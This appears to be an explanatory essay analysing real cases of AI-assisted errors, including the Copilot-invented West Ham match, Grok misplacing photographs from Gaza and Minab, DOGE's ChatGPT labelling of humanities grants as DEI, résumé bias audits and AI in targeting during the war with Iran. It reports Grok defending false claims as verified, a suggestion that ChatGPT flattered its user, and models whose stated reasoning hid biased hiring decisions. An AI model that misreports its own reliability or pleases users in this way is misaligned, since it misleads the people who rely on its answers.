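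On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she no longer had confidence in Guildford (Carey, 2026, *Police missed 'global consequences' of Birmingham ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Two days later, the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, issued a statement responding to Guildford's retirement (IOPC, 2026). The force suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in early March (Police Oracle, 2026, *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban*).

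In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleged that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

### The report's other errors

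Most of the inaccuracies that Cooke listed concern the disorder in Amsterdam. The table gives six of them.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| 500 to 600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals. There was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and most Muslim neighbourhoods are outside it |
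| These fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| They committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch records contain one report of an assault on one driver |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | The records contain three incidents involving flags |
| Several officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

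People can produce errors like these without a language model. Guildford later described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption". Mann thought the figure for the fans came from adding about 400 Israelis in a casino to a group of 50 to 70 in the street. The river claim reverses who did what to whom, as ChatGPT did when it described the whistleblower Brian Hood as a culprit, but an officer reading quickly could have made the same mistake.

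However, the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that several key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query, though its report doesn't identify them all. The West Ham match, which made the headlines, reached the Safety Advisory Group eight days after it had decided on the ban, so it can't have persuaded the group to impose it. The group was also told only that the match had taken place, not how anyone had behaved. But on 10 October, six days before the decision, the gold commander had sent the group's chair a letter about the disorder in Amsterdam, and some of the questionable information in it came from an AI search. If Copilot influenced the original ban, it was more likely through that letter than through the match.

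Even so, the main cause seems to have been a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford agreed that this call was the "tipping point". Nobody recorded the call. The West Midlands officer who took part made handwritten notes, typed them into an email eight days later and did not keep the originals, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

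The force also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but its case to the group focused on the danger from the visitors. It consulted the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Some material in the October report never went through the force's own intelligence checks. Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk and found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced it, as the force gave too much weight to whatever supported its existing view.

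A force in that position is poorly placed to catch a language model's mistakes. Copilot's claims about Amsterdam fitted what officers already believed, so they had little reason to check them. The invented West Ham match, however, supported no particular view. Officers probably didn't question it because it looked like a routine detail.

### Photographs from Gaza and Iran

A model can also make the opposite mistake and make a real event look false. In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, about a picture of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms. Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, had taken it in Gaza City on 2 August, and the girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old from Yemen whose photograph had appeared around the world in 2018. A French MP who had posted the picture then faced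 accusations of spreading disinformation. AFP, which reported on the episode, found that Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, even though Mistral had trained it partly on AFP's articles.

The same thing happened on a larger scale after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. DW confirmed that the footage from the school was authentic. BOOM (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, collected Grok's answers about one widely shared video. Grok first placed it in Pakistan in 2014, the year of an attack on a school in Peshawar, and claimed that "Crowds, damaged building, smoke, debris, silver car" all matched exactly. On 1 March, its answers to other users placed the video at an attack on a school in Kabul in May 2021. Later that day, its answers to some users placed the footage in Minab after all and included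 the claim that it "matches 100% with today's event".

Grok wrote all three answers with the same certainty, though at most one could be right. Its list of matching details is no better as evidence than its certainty, since BOOM found visible inconsistencies with the Pakistani footage and no archive material that matched. Fact-checkers usually give a list like this when they announce a match, so a model that has already written "Pakistan" is likely to add one.

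An assistant that accepts pictures typically converts each part of the image into a list of numbers, which the language model processes together with the text. The model then writes a likely answer, whereas a reverse image search looks for a copy of the picture. So an old photograph with a similar subject can affect the answer even if few of its details match the picture. As with the coded messages, the model can give a common answer instead of one that fits the evidence better.

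Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the details of a picture fit Gaza five times better than Yemen, but that the model's training has linked pictures of starving girls with Yemen 100 times as often. The odds then favour Yemen by 100 to 5, or 20 to 1. If the event took place after training, the training text contains no caption for it, and only the conversation or retrieved documents can supply the right place.

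Nobody outside xAI, which develops Grok, can check how Grok reached these answers. But Le Chat's mistake supports this account, because two companies' models are more likely to share a strong association from their training text than to make the same random error. The places Grok named, Peshawar and Kabul, also support it, since both cities have had notorious attacks on schools.

Retrieval could have corrected the error about Minab, and may eventually have done so. Grok's third answer cited the Spanish news agency EFE and Iranian state media. But Grok can also draw on posts on X, where people were already claiming that the pictures were old. In EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a summary of fact-checks by European broadcasters, a journalist at Spain's RTVE says Grok kept repeating its mistake "for hours" and called the media reports a hoax. It accepted messages from disinformation accounts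 that offered no evidence. When enough posts connect a picture with Kabul, "Kabul" becomes a more likely continuation, even if the people posting know nothing about the picture.

#### Why objections did not help

When users challenged the answer about Yemen, Grok replied that it did not spread fake news and relied on verified sources. It later admitted the error but repeated it the next day.

A user who writes "that's wrong" adds no information about where a photograph was taken. The model's first answer is still in the conversation, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models tend to be more confident in an answer that appears as their own. Also, in the text a model learns from, fact-checkers usually defend their findings against angry objections.

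The relapse is simpler to explain, because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters. When a user gets Grok to say that the girl is in Gaza, the correction exists only in the text of that conversation, unless the operator stores it somewhere the model can use later. Otherwise, the model relies on the same associations as before when someone starts a new conversation.

EFE's journalists complained publicly about Grok's claim that their video from Minab was an old clip from Kabul, but Ara (2026) reports that the correction did not go viral, while the false verification kept circulating. The broadcasters established the location by comparing satellite images of the area with videos from witnesses. Buildings and streets can identify a place because they differ between towns, whereas smoke and rubble look much the same in Minab, Peshawar and Kabul.

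### Hot springs in Weldborough

In January 2026, Australian media reported that tourists were arriving in Weldborough, a village in the forests of north-east Tasmania, to look for hot springs. The village has none, and its river is cold. The tourists had read about the springs in an article on a tour company's website about the best hot springs in Tasmania. Kristy Probert, who runs the village's hotel, had to explain the mistake to them.

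The company's owner, Scott Hennessey, confirmed to the national broadcaster, the ABC, that AI had produced the text. He had hired an outside firm for the company's marketing, and the article went online without his usual check while he was abroad. His account makes this case clearer than most, though it doesn't reveal the prompt. The type of article suggests an explanation. Lists of the best hot springs exist for many regions, and such a list needs several entries. Tasmania has very few hot springs, so a model that keeps writing the list has to fill it with something, and a remote village with a river is a plausible setting. As with Michael Batkin's sport, the text called for a detail that the facts didn't provide.

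### The uninhabited islands on the US tariff list

In other cases, people have blamed a chatbot on much weaker evidence. On 2 April 2025, the White House published a list of new tariffs that included a 10 per cent tariff on Heard and McDonald Islands, an uninhabited Australian territory near Antarctica. Many commentators concluded that a chatbot had drawn up the list.

Their main evidence was the formula. The journalist James Surowiecki worked out that the rates came from the US trade deficit in goods with each country, divided by US imports from it and then halved, with a minimum of 10 per cent:

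tariff = ½ × (imports − exports) / imports

If the US imports goods worth $100 million from a country and exports $60 million to it, the deficit is 40 per cent of imports, and the tariff is half that, or 20 per cent. *The Verge* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all suggested similar formulas when users asked for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. A chatbot could therefore have supplied the formula, but dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest answer to that question, and an official in a hurry could easily have thought of it. The similarity would be much better evidence that a chatbot was used if the formula were strange.

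The formula doesn't explain the islands either, but trade records explain them rather well. *The Guardian* found that US data showed imports worth $1.4 million from Heard and McDonald Islands in 2022, nearly all of it machinery and electrical goods. Because the islands are uninhabited, the newspaper checked shipping records and found goods listed with the wrong place of origin. The islands have their own code, HM, in the international list of countries and territories, so one wrong code on a form is enough to record trade that never happened. Anyone who applied the formula to every territory in the data would have included the islands, whether or not they used a chatbot.

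Norfolk Island, another Australian territory, is a better test because its rate was not the minimum. The White House list gave it 29 per cent, although Australia itself got 10. The 29 is half of the 58 per cent listed beside it, and follows from a recorded trade deficit with an island of about 2,000 people. *The Guardian* traced part of this trade to mislabelled shipments as well. A spreadsheet with bad data would produce exactly 29, while a language model writing plausible text would have had no particular reason to choose that number.

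The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave another reason for including the islands: exporters could otherwise send goods through any territory missing from the list. He may have come up with this reason afterwards, but it doesn't involve a chatbot either. Someone in the administration may still have asked one for the formula, but nobody has produced a prompt, a log or a witness to show that this happened. In Birmingham, it took a witness to establish that Copilot had supplied the West Ham match.

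## Grants, recruits and job applicants judged by a word or a name

Nobody has produced a prompt for the tariff list, but in a lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants, the court received the prompt and text given to ChatGPT, along with a spreadsheet of its answers. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects, had awarded the grants. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients learned that their grants, worth over $100 million in total, had been cancelled.

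President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut costs. Its staff chose which grants to end partly by asking ChatGPT whether each project related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose label for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. The fullest account is in federal judge Colleen McMahon's ruling of 7 May 2026 (McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

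### One question, 1,162 descriptions

In January 2025, an executive order required agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related topics as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders and soon took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or with grants before.

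Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for keywords he called "Detection Codes", including "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. One grant he put under "Craziest" would have let people explore two sites in the American Southwest in virtual reality, guided by Native Americans whose ancestors had lived in the region.

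Fox then used ChatGPT to assess the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. He submitted 1,162 descriptions, according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued. If NEH staff had already flagged a grant as a possible problem, he marked it as DEI without further distinction.

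ChatGPT received only the short description in the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh did not look at the applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites either. Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted he wasn't sure how it interpreted the term.

All the projects in this table got a "Yes".

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation, shortened |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's new pavilion with a whale skeleton | It creates an inclusive experience |
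| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Digitising tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| A museum of ornamental metalwork in Memphis | It promotes understanding and inclusivity in the field |
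| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials to favour plastics |
| A course in medical humanities at Georgetown University | It improves the well-being of students |

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that a grant for the museum's heating and cooling system also received a "Yes".

### From a word to a "yes"

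The prompt made the first token of the answer the decision. Leave aside every token except "Yes" and "No", and let d be the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". The softmax function then reduces to

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain description of a whaling exhibition gives a d of −1, which makes the chance of "Yes" 27 per cent. In its real description, the museum also promised an "inclusive" experience, meaning roughly that all visitors would get something out of it. If that word, which is closely associated with the name of the category, adds 2 to d, the chance of "Yes" rises to 73 per cent. The spreadsheet records only the answer, so a reader can't tell how certain a "Yes" was.

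The words "at all" make matters worse because even a weak connection then counts. Suppose a description touches on ten themes, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of counting as related to DEI under some reading of the term. The chance that at least one counts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A definition would have ruled out many of these readings. Without one, the model had to rely on how people use the term in its training text, where universities and museums often discuss inclusion, heritage and access in the same documents. McMahon notes that descriptions with general references to "history", "culture" or "identity" often got a "Yes".

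The prompt also left no room for "I can't tell from this description". Many of the descriptions would have deserved that answer.

The model wrote its explanation after its decision, so the explanation could not inform the decision. Once "Yes." is in the text, the likely continuation is a sentence that sounds like a reason. The explanation for the Roman laws project summarizes it fairly but gives no connection to DEI. Asking for the explanation first might have helped, since models in other tests did better when the deciding fact came before the answer, but the definition would still have been missing.

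McMahon suggests another cause. ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, but the results can be explained without it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". If each description went into a separate conversation, the model's input would not have included the earlier requests.

ChatGPT answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions. Picking out the project about an ethnic minority is a reasonable reading of "relates to DEI", and so is the "Yes" it gave a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Better prompting would have removed the projects on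 whales and Roman laws from the list but kept these two.

ChatGPT didn't follow the prompt's simpler instructions reliably either. According to ACLS, the prompt also told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Anyone reading the answer about the plastics industry would have noticed that it contains "This description" and runs to about 170 characters, well over the limit.

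### How much depended on the answers

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived. ChatGPT or the earlier staff review had labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled the roughly 420 grants without that label because they dated from the Biden administration.

A "Yes" was therefore enough to end a grant, and Cavanaugh confirmed that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep. But fewer than one in ten of the grants marked "No" survived, so many of the absurdly labelled projects would probably have lost their money even if ChatGPT had classified them correctly. The survivors were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. The labels still did harm, because DOGE used them to justify the cancellations in public, but ChatGPT probably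 changed the outcome for fewer grants than the count of 1,057 suggests.

A person could easily have caught the bad answers, since reading all 1,162, at about 20 words each, would take less than two hours. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a project continue wherever the stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected this. McDonald had conceded in the same email that the decision was theirs, although the law gives the agency's head authority over the grants. He testified that nobody had told him the reasons came from ChatGPT. The cancellation notices went out under his name, which DOGE staff had typed in.

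### The government's defence and the ruling

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step" and said he had used them to highlight what in a description might relate to DEI. He believed he was following instructions. The Advocate quotes his testimony that an executive order had called for an end to DEI spending, "and that was the lens". Government lawyers argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT rather than the government.

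A tool that suggests candidates is much less dangerous than one that decides, but only if a person reviews its suggestions. Fox's first point therefore depends on whether he reviewed ChatGPT's answers, and neither he nor the government could name a single grant that he had kept after disagreeing with a "Yes". When lawyers asked him about particular answers, he defended them. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

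McMahon compared the government's argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and copied the answers into its lists, so the classifications were the government's own. She pointed out that lawyers who file briefs with fake AI-generated citations could make the same excuse, and courts punish them anyway.

The government also argued that it was cutting waste and carrying out the priorities of an elected president. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), Cavanaugh had no regrets about people who lost income, because he thought reducing the federal deficit from $2 trillion to nearly zero was more important. DOGE put the savings from the NEH grants at $163 million, about 0.008 per cent of that deficit. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for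 future grants within the law, but she found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects before cancelling them.

She declared the cancellations unlawful because they punished people for their viewpoints, because they used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as criteria, and because DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The government must withdraw the notices and may not cancel the grants again for the same reasons. The order does not require it to pay the money immediately, and some recipients may need a separate lawsuit to get it.

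The result did not depend on whether the labels were accurate. The government had argued that the court would have to examine whether each grant was about DEI. McMahon replied that many plainly weren't, but that DOGE's reason for ending them was what mattered. A correct "Yes" for the Holocaust documentary was therefore as unlawful a basis for ending a grant as the "Yes" for the whaling museum.

### Recruits with "officer" in their résumés

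A single word apparently had a similar effect at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was hiring 10,000 new officers in 2025. Recruits who had worked in law enforcement took a four-week online course, while others needed eight weeks at an academy in Georgia that covered immigration law and handling a gun. NBC News reported in January 2026 that an AI tool meant to find the experienced recruits had picked out people with the word "officer" in their résumés. Some had been compliance officers, who check that a company follows the rules. Others had written that they wanted to become ICE officers.

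The story relies on two unnamed law enforcement officials, who called the tool AI, but that doesn't establish that it was a language model. A simple search for "officer" would make these mistakes, whereas a good language model that read the whole résumé would probably distinguish a compliance officer from a police officer. But ChatGPT behaved much like a keyword search in the whaling museum case. Without the tool's instructions or output, nobody outside the agency can tell which kind of system failed.

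The officials said that the tool had marked most new applicants as experienced, though many were not. They did not say exactly how many people took the wrong course. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 applicants have been police officers and all of them use the word. If half of the other 800 also use it, which is plausible in applications for a job with that title, the tool selects 600 people, 400 of them wrongly. It still finds every real police officer, so a test that checked only for missed officers would have shown no errors.

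The agency noticed the error in the autumn, a little over a month into the hiring campaign. It began checking résumés by hand and bringing recruits back for the training they had missed. Field offices also give new officers some training before sending them out. These measures limit the likely harm, but the officials could not rule out that some recruits had already gone into the field without the full course.

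### "Munchable" contracts for veterans' care

Another DOGE project used a language model to sort contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote a script that sent text from each contract to the model and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. ProPublica obtained the code and the resulting list, and published its findings in June 2025.

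Unlike Fox, Lavingia did define his category. He counted as munchable work several steps removed from patients, DEI programmes, and any services that the department's own staff could easily provide, but not direct patient care. But the model couldn't apply this definition reliably because the contracts lacked some of the information it required. Whether staff can take over the maintenance of a machine depends on who works at the hospital and what they can do, and a contract with an outside company seldom includes that information.

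The script also sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is a few pages. Government contracts often begin with forms, addresses and standard clauses, and describe the work later. A model given only the opening pages still has to answer, and its likely answer depends on whatever those pages mention.

The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The repetition suggests that the model either took the figure from something the documents had in common or defaulted to one likely number when it found no clear total. Sorting the list by value would have revealed the problem immediately.

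The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. That doesn't prove the tool caused those cancellations, because the department was also looking for savings by other means and didn't publish its reasons.

Lavingia defended his list by saying it was never meant to be final. He told ProPublica that mistakes had surely been made and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and act on its output without checking it. The department defended the review as common sense. A rough first pass can save people a lot of reading, provided they then read the listed contracts. It works less well if the list values a $35,000 contract at $34 million, because cancelling it then looks like a large saving.

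### Identical résumés, different names

A name can lead a model to generate false stories about a person, but it can also change the model's decision about that person even when the output contains nothing false. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same résumé under different names. If the decisions differ by more than the random variation between runs, the name caused the difference.

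In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked models whether to interview job applicants whose names suggested that they were Black or white, male or female. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove any bias. It stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points.

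The differences consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The models also inferred race from details such as the college an applicant had attended, so names weren't necessary. Their written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part.

The formula for "Yes" and "No" may partly explain why the added details matter. Suppose a name adds 0.5 to d. If a model would accept nearly everyone, with a d of 4, the name raises the chance of an interview only from 98.2 to 98.9 per cent. If strict instructions lower d to 0, the same name raises it from 50 to 62 per cent. A test with easy decisions can therefore miss a preference that appears with borderline candidates. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation, and the company descriptions may have had their own effects.

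Other audits found effects that differed in size and direction. Hayate Iso and colleagues, in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), found that recent models showed little bias by race or sex when they matched résumés to job descriptions, although an applicant's educational background still influenced them. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found a strong bias in the opposite direction to Karvonen and Marks, with white-associated names favoured in 85 per cent of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. Wilson and Caliskan studied models that turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close they are to the job description, while Karvonen and Marks studied assistants that had been through post-training. The results may differ because the first kind of model keeps associations from its training text, while developers trained the second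 kind to avoid them and overcorrected, but this is a guess.

For employers, these results mean that a finding about one model or prompt is weak evidence about another. Employers who use such systems can fairly reply that human recruiters are biased too. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to real employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more replies than those with Black-sounding ones. A model with a gap of a few points could well be an improvement. However, thousands of firms may use the same model, so an applicant it marks down at one firm may be marked down at all of them, whereas one recruiter's prejudice affects only one firm's applicants.

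Telling the models to be fair was not enough in the realistic tests. Karvonen and Marks got better results by locating the directions in the models' internal state that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralising them while the models were running. This brought the gap below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability. The method requires access to a model's internal state, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

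## The strikes on Police Park and the Minab school

Israel reportedly bombed Police Park in Tehran in early March 2026, and the foreign-policy analyst Trita Parsi suggested that an AI system had picked the park because of its name. Researchers can test whether a name changed a model's decision about a résumé by swapping the name and running the model again, but nobody outside the Israeli military can run that test for the park. The US and Israel had begun an air campaign against Iran on 28 February, and missiles hit a primary school in Minab that day. Grok later wrongly placed footage of the school in Pakistan and Kabul. Much more is known about how the school became a target than about how the park did, although AI's part in the school strike is still disputed.

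### A park with "police" in its name

Parsi is executive vice president of the Quincy Institute, a US think tank. On 5 March he wrote on X that Israel had bombed Police Park, which had nothing to do with the police. "But it appears AI identified it as a ...", he wrote, because Israel was bombing all government-related buildings and nobody had checked that this was just a park (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

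The park is in the city's fourth district. It used to be called Pomegranate Garden, and the new name was part of an effort to improve its reputation after it attracted drug users.

Parsi's guess is consistent with the wider campaign. Satellite images show strikes on at least 15 police stations and other police-related buildings in Tehran in the first three days of March. ACLED, which records armed conflicts, counted more than 900 US and Israeli strikes in roughly the first two weeks of the war, over 100 of them aimed at police facilities. Planners working at that pace need long lists of police sites, and a list compiled by searching for the word "police" could easily include Police Park.

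The story remains a guess, because no public statement confirms what the intended target was, whether any AI system proposed it, or whether the name played a part. Some people have since repeated it as fact, leaving out "it appears". Claims about the wider campaign have also been repeated as fact. OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), an incident database entry dated 5 March and labelled as AI-generated, attributes wrongful strikes on civilian sites partly to "algorithmic errors". Common Dreams noted in its article on Parsi's post that it was not publicly known whether AI had been involved in any of the war's deadliest attacks. The Police Park story, like the idea that a chatbot drew up the US tariff list, is easy to believe because people expect AI to make that kind of mistake.

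Even the strike on Police Park is poorly documented. Al Jazeera's *Why have the US and Israel bombed more than 75 Iranian police* (2026) used field reports and satellite images to verify damage to at least 75 internal security sites between 28 February and 10 March, 31 of them in Tehran. It doesn't mention Police Park. The omission is only weak evidence against the strike, because the survey covered security sites and commercial satellite companies restricted their images of the region from 6 March.

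There is better evidence for a strike on Zibashahr Park in Shiraz. New Lines Magazine used videos, satellite images and maps to show that the strike directly hit the park on 5 March. The park contained a base for emergency workers, and local officials said 20 people died. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence for Police Park.

### Other explanations for the bombing

Israel may have bombed the park deliberately because security forces were using it. ACLED cites reports that Iranian units had moved to schools, mosques and sports complexes after strikes on their usual bases. Iran International's *Israeli airstrikes hit more checkpoints in Tehran* (2026) similarly reports that the Israeli army said it had hit an emergency command centre in a former football club. The army has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible, and a park has plenty of room for vehicles. If so,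 Parsi could be right that the park normally has nothing to do with the police but wrong about why Israel bombed it.

The bombs may also have been meant for something nearby. Amnesty International (2026) found that strikes in the Resalat neighbourhood of Tehran hit a base of the Basij paramilitary force and three nearby buildings, killing 16 civilians. METIS's *Missile event in Tehran* (2026), an automatically compiled listing that doesn't verify its sources, reports an Israeli attack on a traffic police building in the park's district on 10 March. That was five days after Parsi's post, so it can't be the strike he described, but it suggests the area had at least one police target.

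A person may instead have made the mistake that Parsi attributed to AI. An analyst skimming a list of place names could have missed the word "park". A simple keyword search, like the one that may have picked out compliance officers for ICE, could have produced the same error. A language model seems a less likely cause, because almost any current model would answer that Police Park is a park if asked what kind of place it is. It might still go wrong if told to find anything at all connected with the police, as ChatGPT did with grants and DEI.

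The park's name is some evidence against a random miss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Tehran has 2,000 parks and only one has "police" in its name. If stray bombs hit ten parks at random, the chance that Police Park is among them is 1 in 200. If someone was choosing targets by name, the chance might be 1 in 2, which is 100 times higher. So if the strike happened, a random miss is a poor explanation. But the calculation doesn't distinguish between an AI system, a keyword search and a careless analyst, since the same word would have misled all three. It also doesn't rule out that the target was a police unit in the park or a police building next to it.

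### How a school stayed on record as a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stands on land that was once part of a military compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US air strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. President Trump at first tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

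Reported death tolls differ. The state media figure below comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Amnesty's figure from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), and both UN figures from EconoTimes.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | At least 175, many of them children |
| Amnesty International | Over 150, including at least 120 children |
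| UN communication, July | At least 168, from information the UN had received |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |

The mistake began with an outdated US intelligence record that classified the building as a naval facility, which it had once been. After it became a school, walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base, and a playground and sports markings appeared. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that these changes were visible in satellite images years before the attack.

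The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never received the information. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. According to the *New York Times*, the images used for the strike were seven years old.

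The old classification then reached the target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal procedure from interviews with former military leaders. The US has compiled lists of possible targets in Iran over decades, and military lawyers examine them. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers recheck each target and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something seems odd. Reviewers who saw only the old record and old images had little reason to ask for a comparison. A search of public sources would have given them a reason, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

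The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late. According to The Decoder, some of the target data the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Even a low rate of change adds up if nobody updates the records. If 1 per cent of listed sites changed their use each year (an invented rate), 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 per cent, of the records would be wrong after seven years, and about 18 per cent after 20 years. On a list of 1,000 targets, that is roughly 70 or 180 sites.

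Militaries made such mistakes long before they had language models. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos, who had seen a similar error as an intelligence officer in the 1999 Kosovo war, suspected an intelligence failure at Minab early on. In that war, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American target databases still listed at its old address. Crootof (2026) also places Minab in a series of mistaken US strikes, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians.

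A language model given the Minab record would probably have described the building as an IRGC naval facility. That would have been both a likely continuation and an accurate summary of the record. The answer would still have been false, even if the model had not invented anything or confused two places, because the record left out a crucial fact.

### What Maven and Claude do

The US planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme from the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google did the early work but pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested (Defense One, 2026), and Palantir took over.

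Maven combines satellite images, radar, informants' reports and other data in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff decide which to hit first and propose weapons for each. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls it a "data-fusion and decision-support program". Some of its parts are classifiers rather than language models, including software that recognises objects in images. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, this software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Air Force Times cites these figures in connection with Minab, but they don't explain that strike, because the building was at the location listed in the database and the mistake was about who used it.

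Claude, Anthropic's language model, is one component of Maven, and accounts of its role differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), lists "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. However, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up lists of targets.

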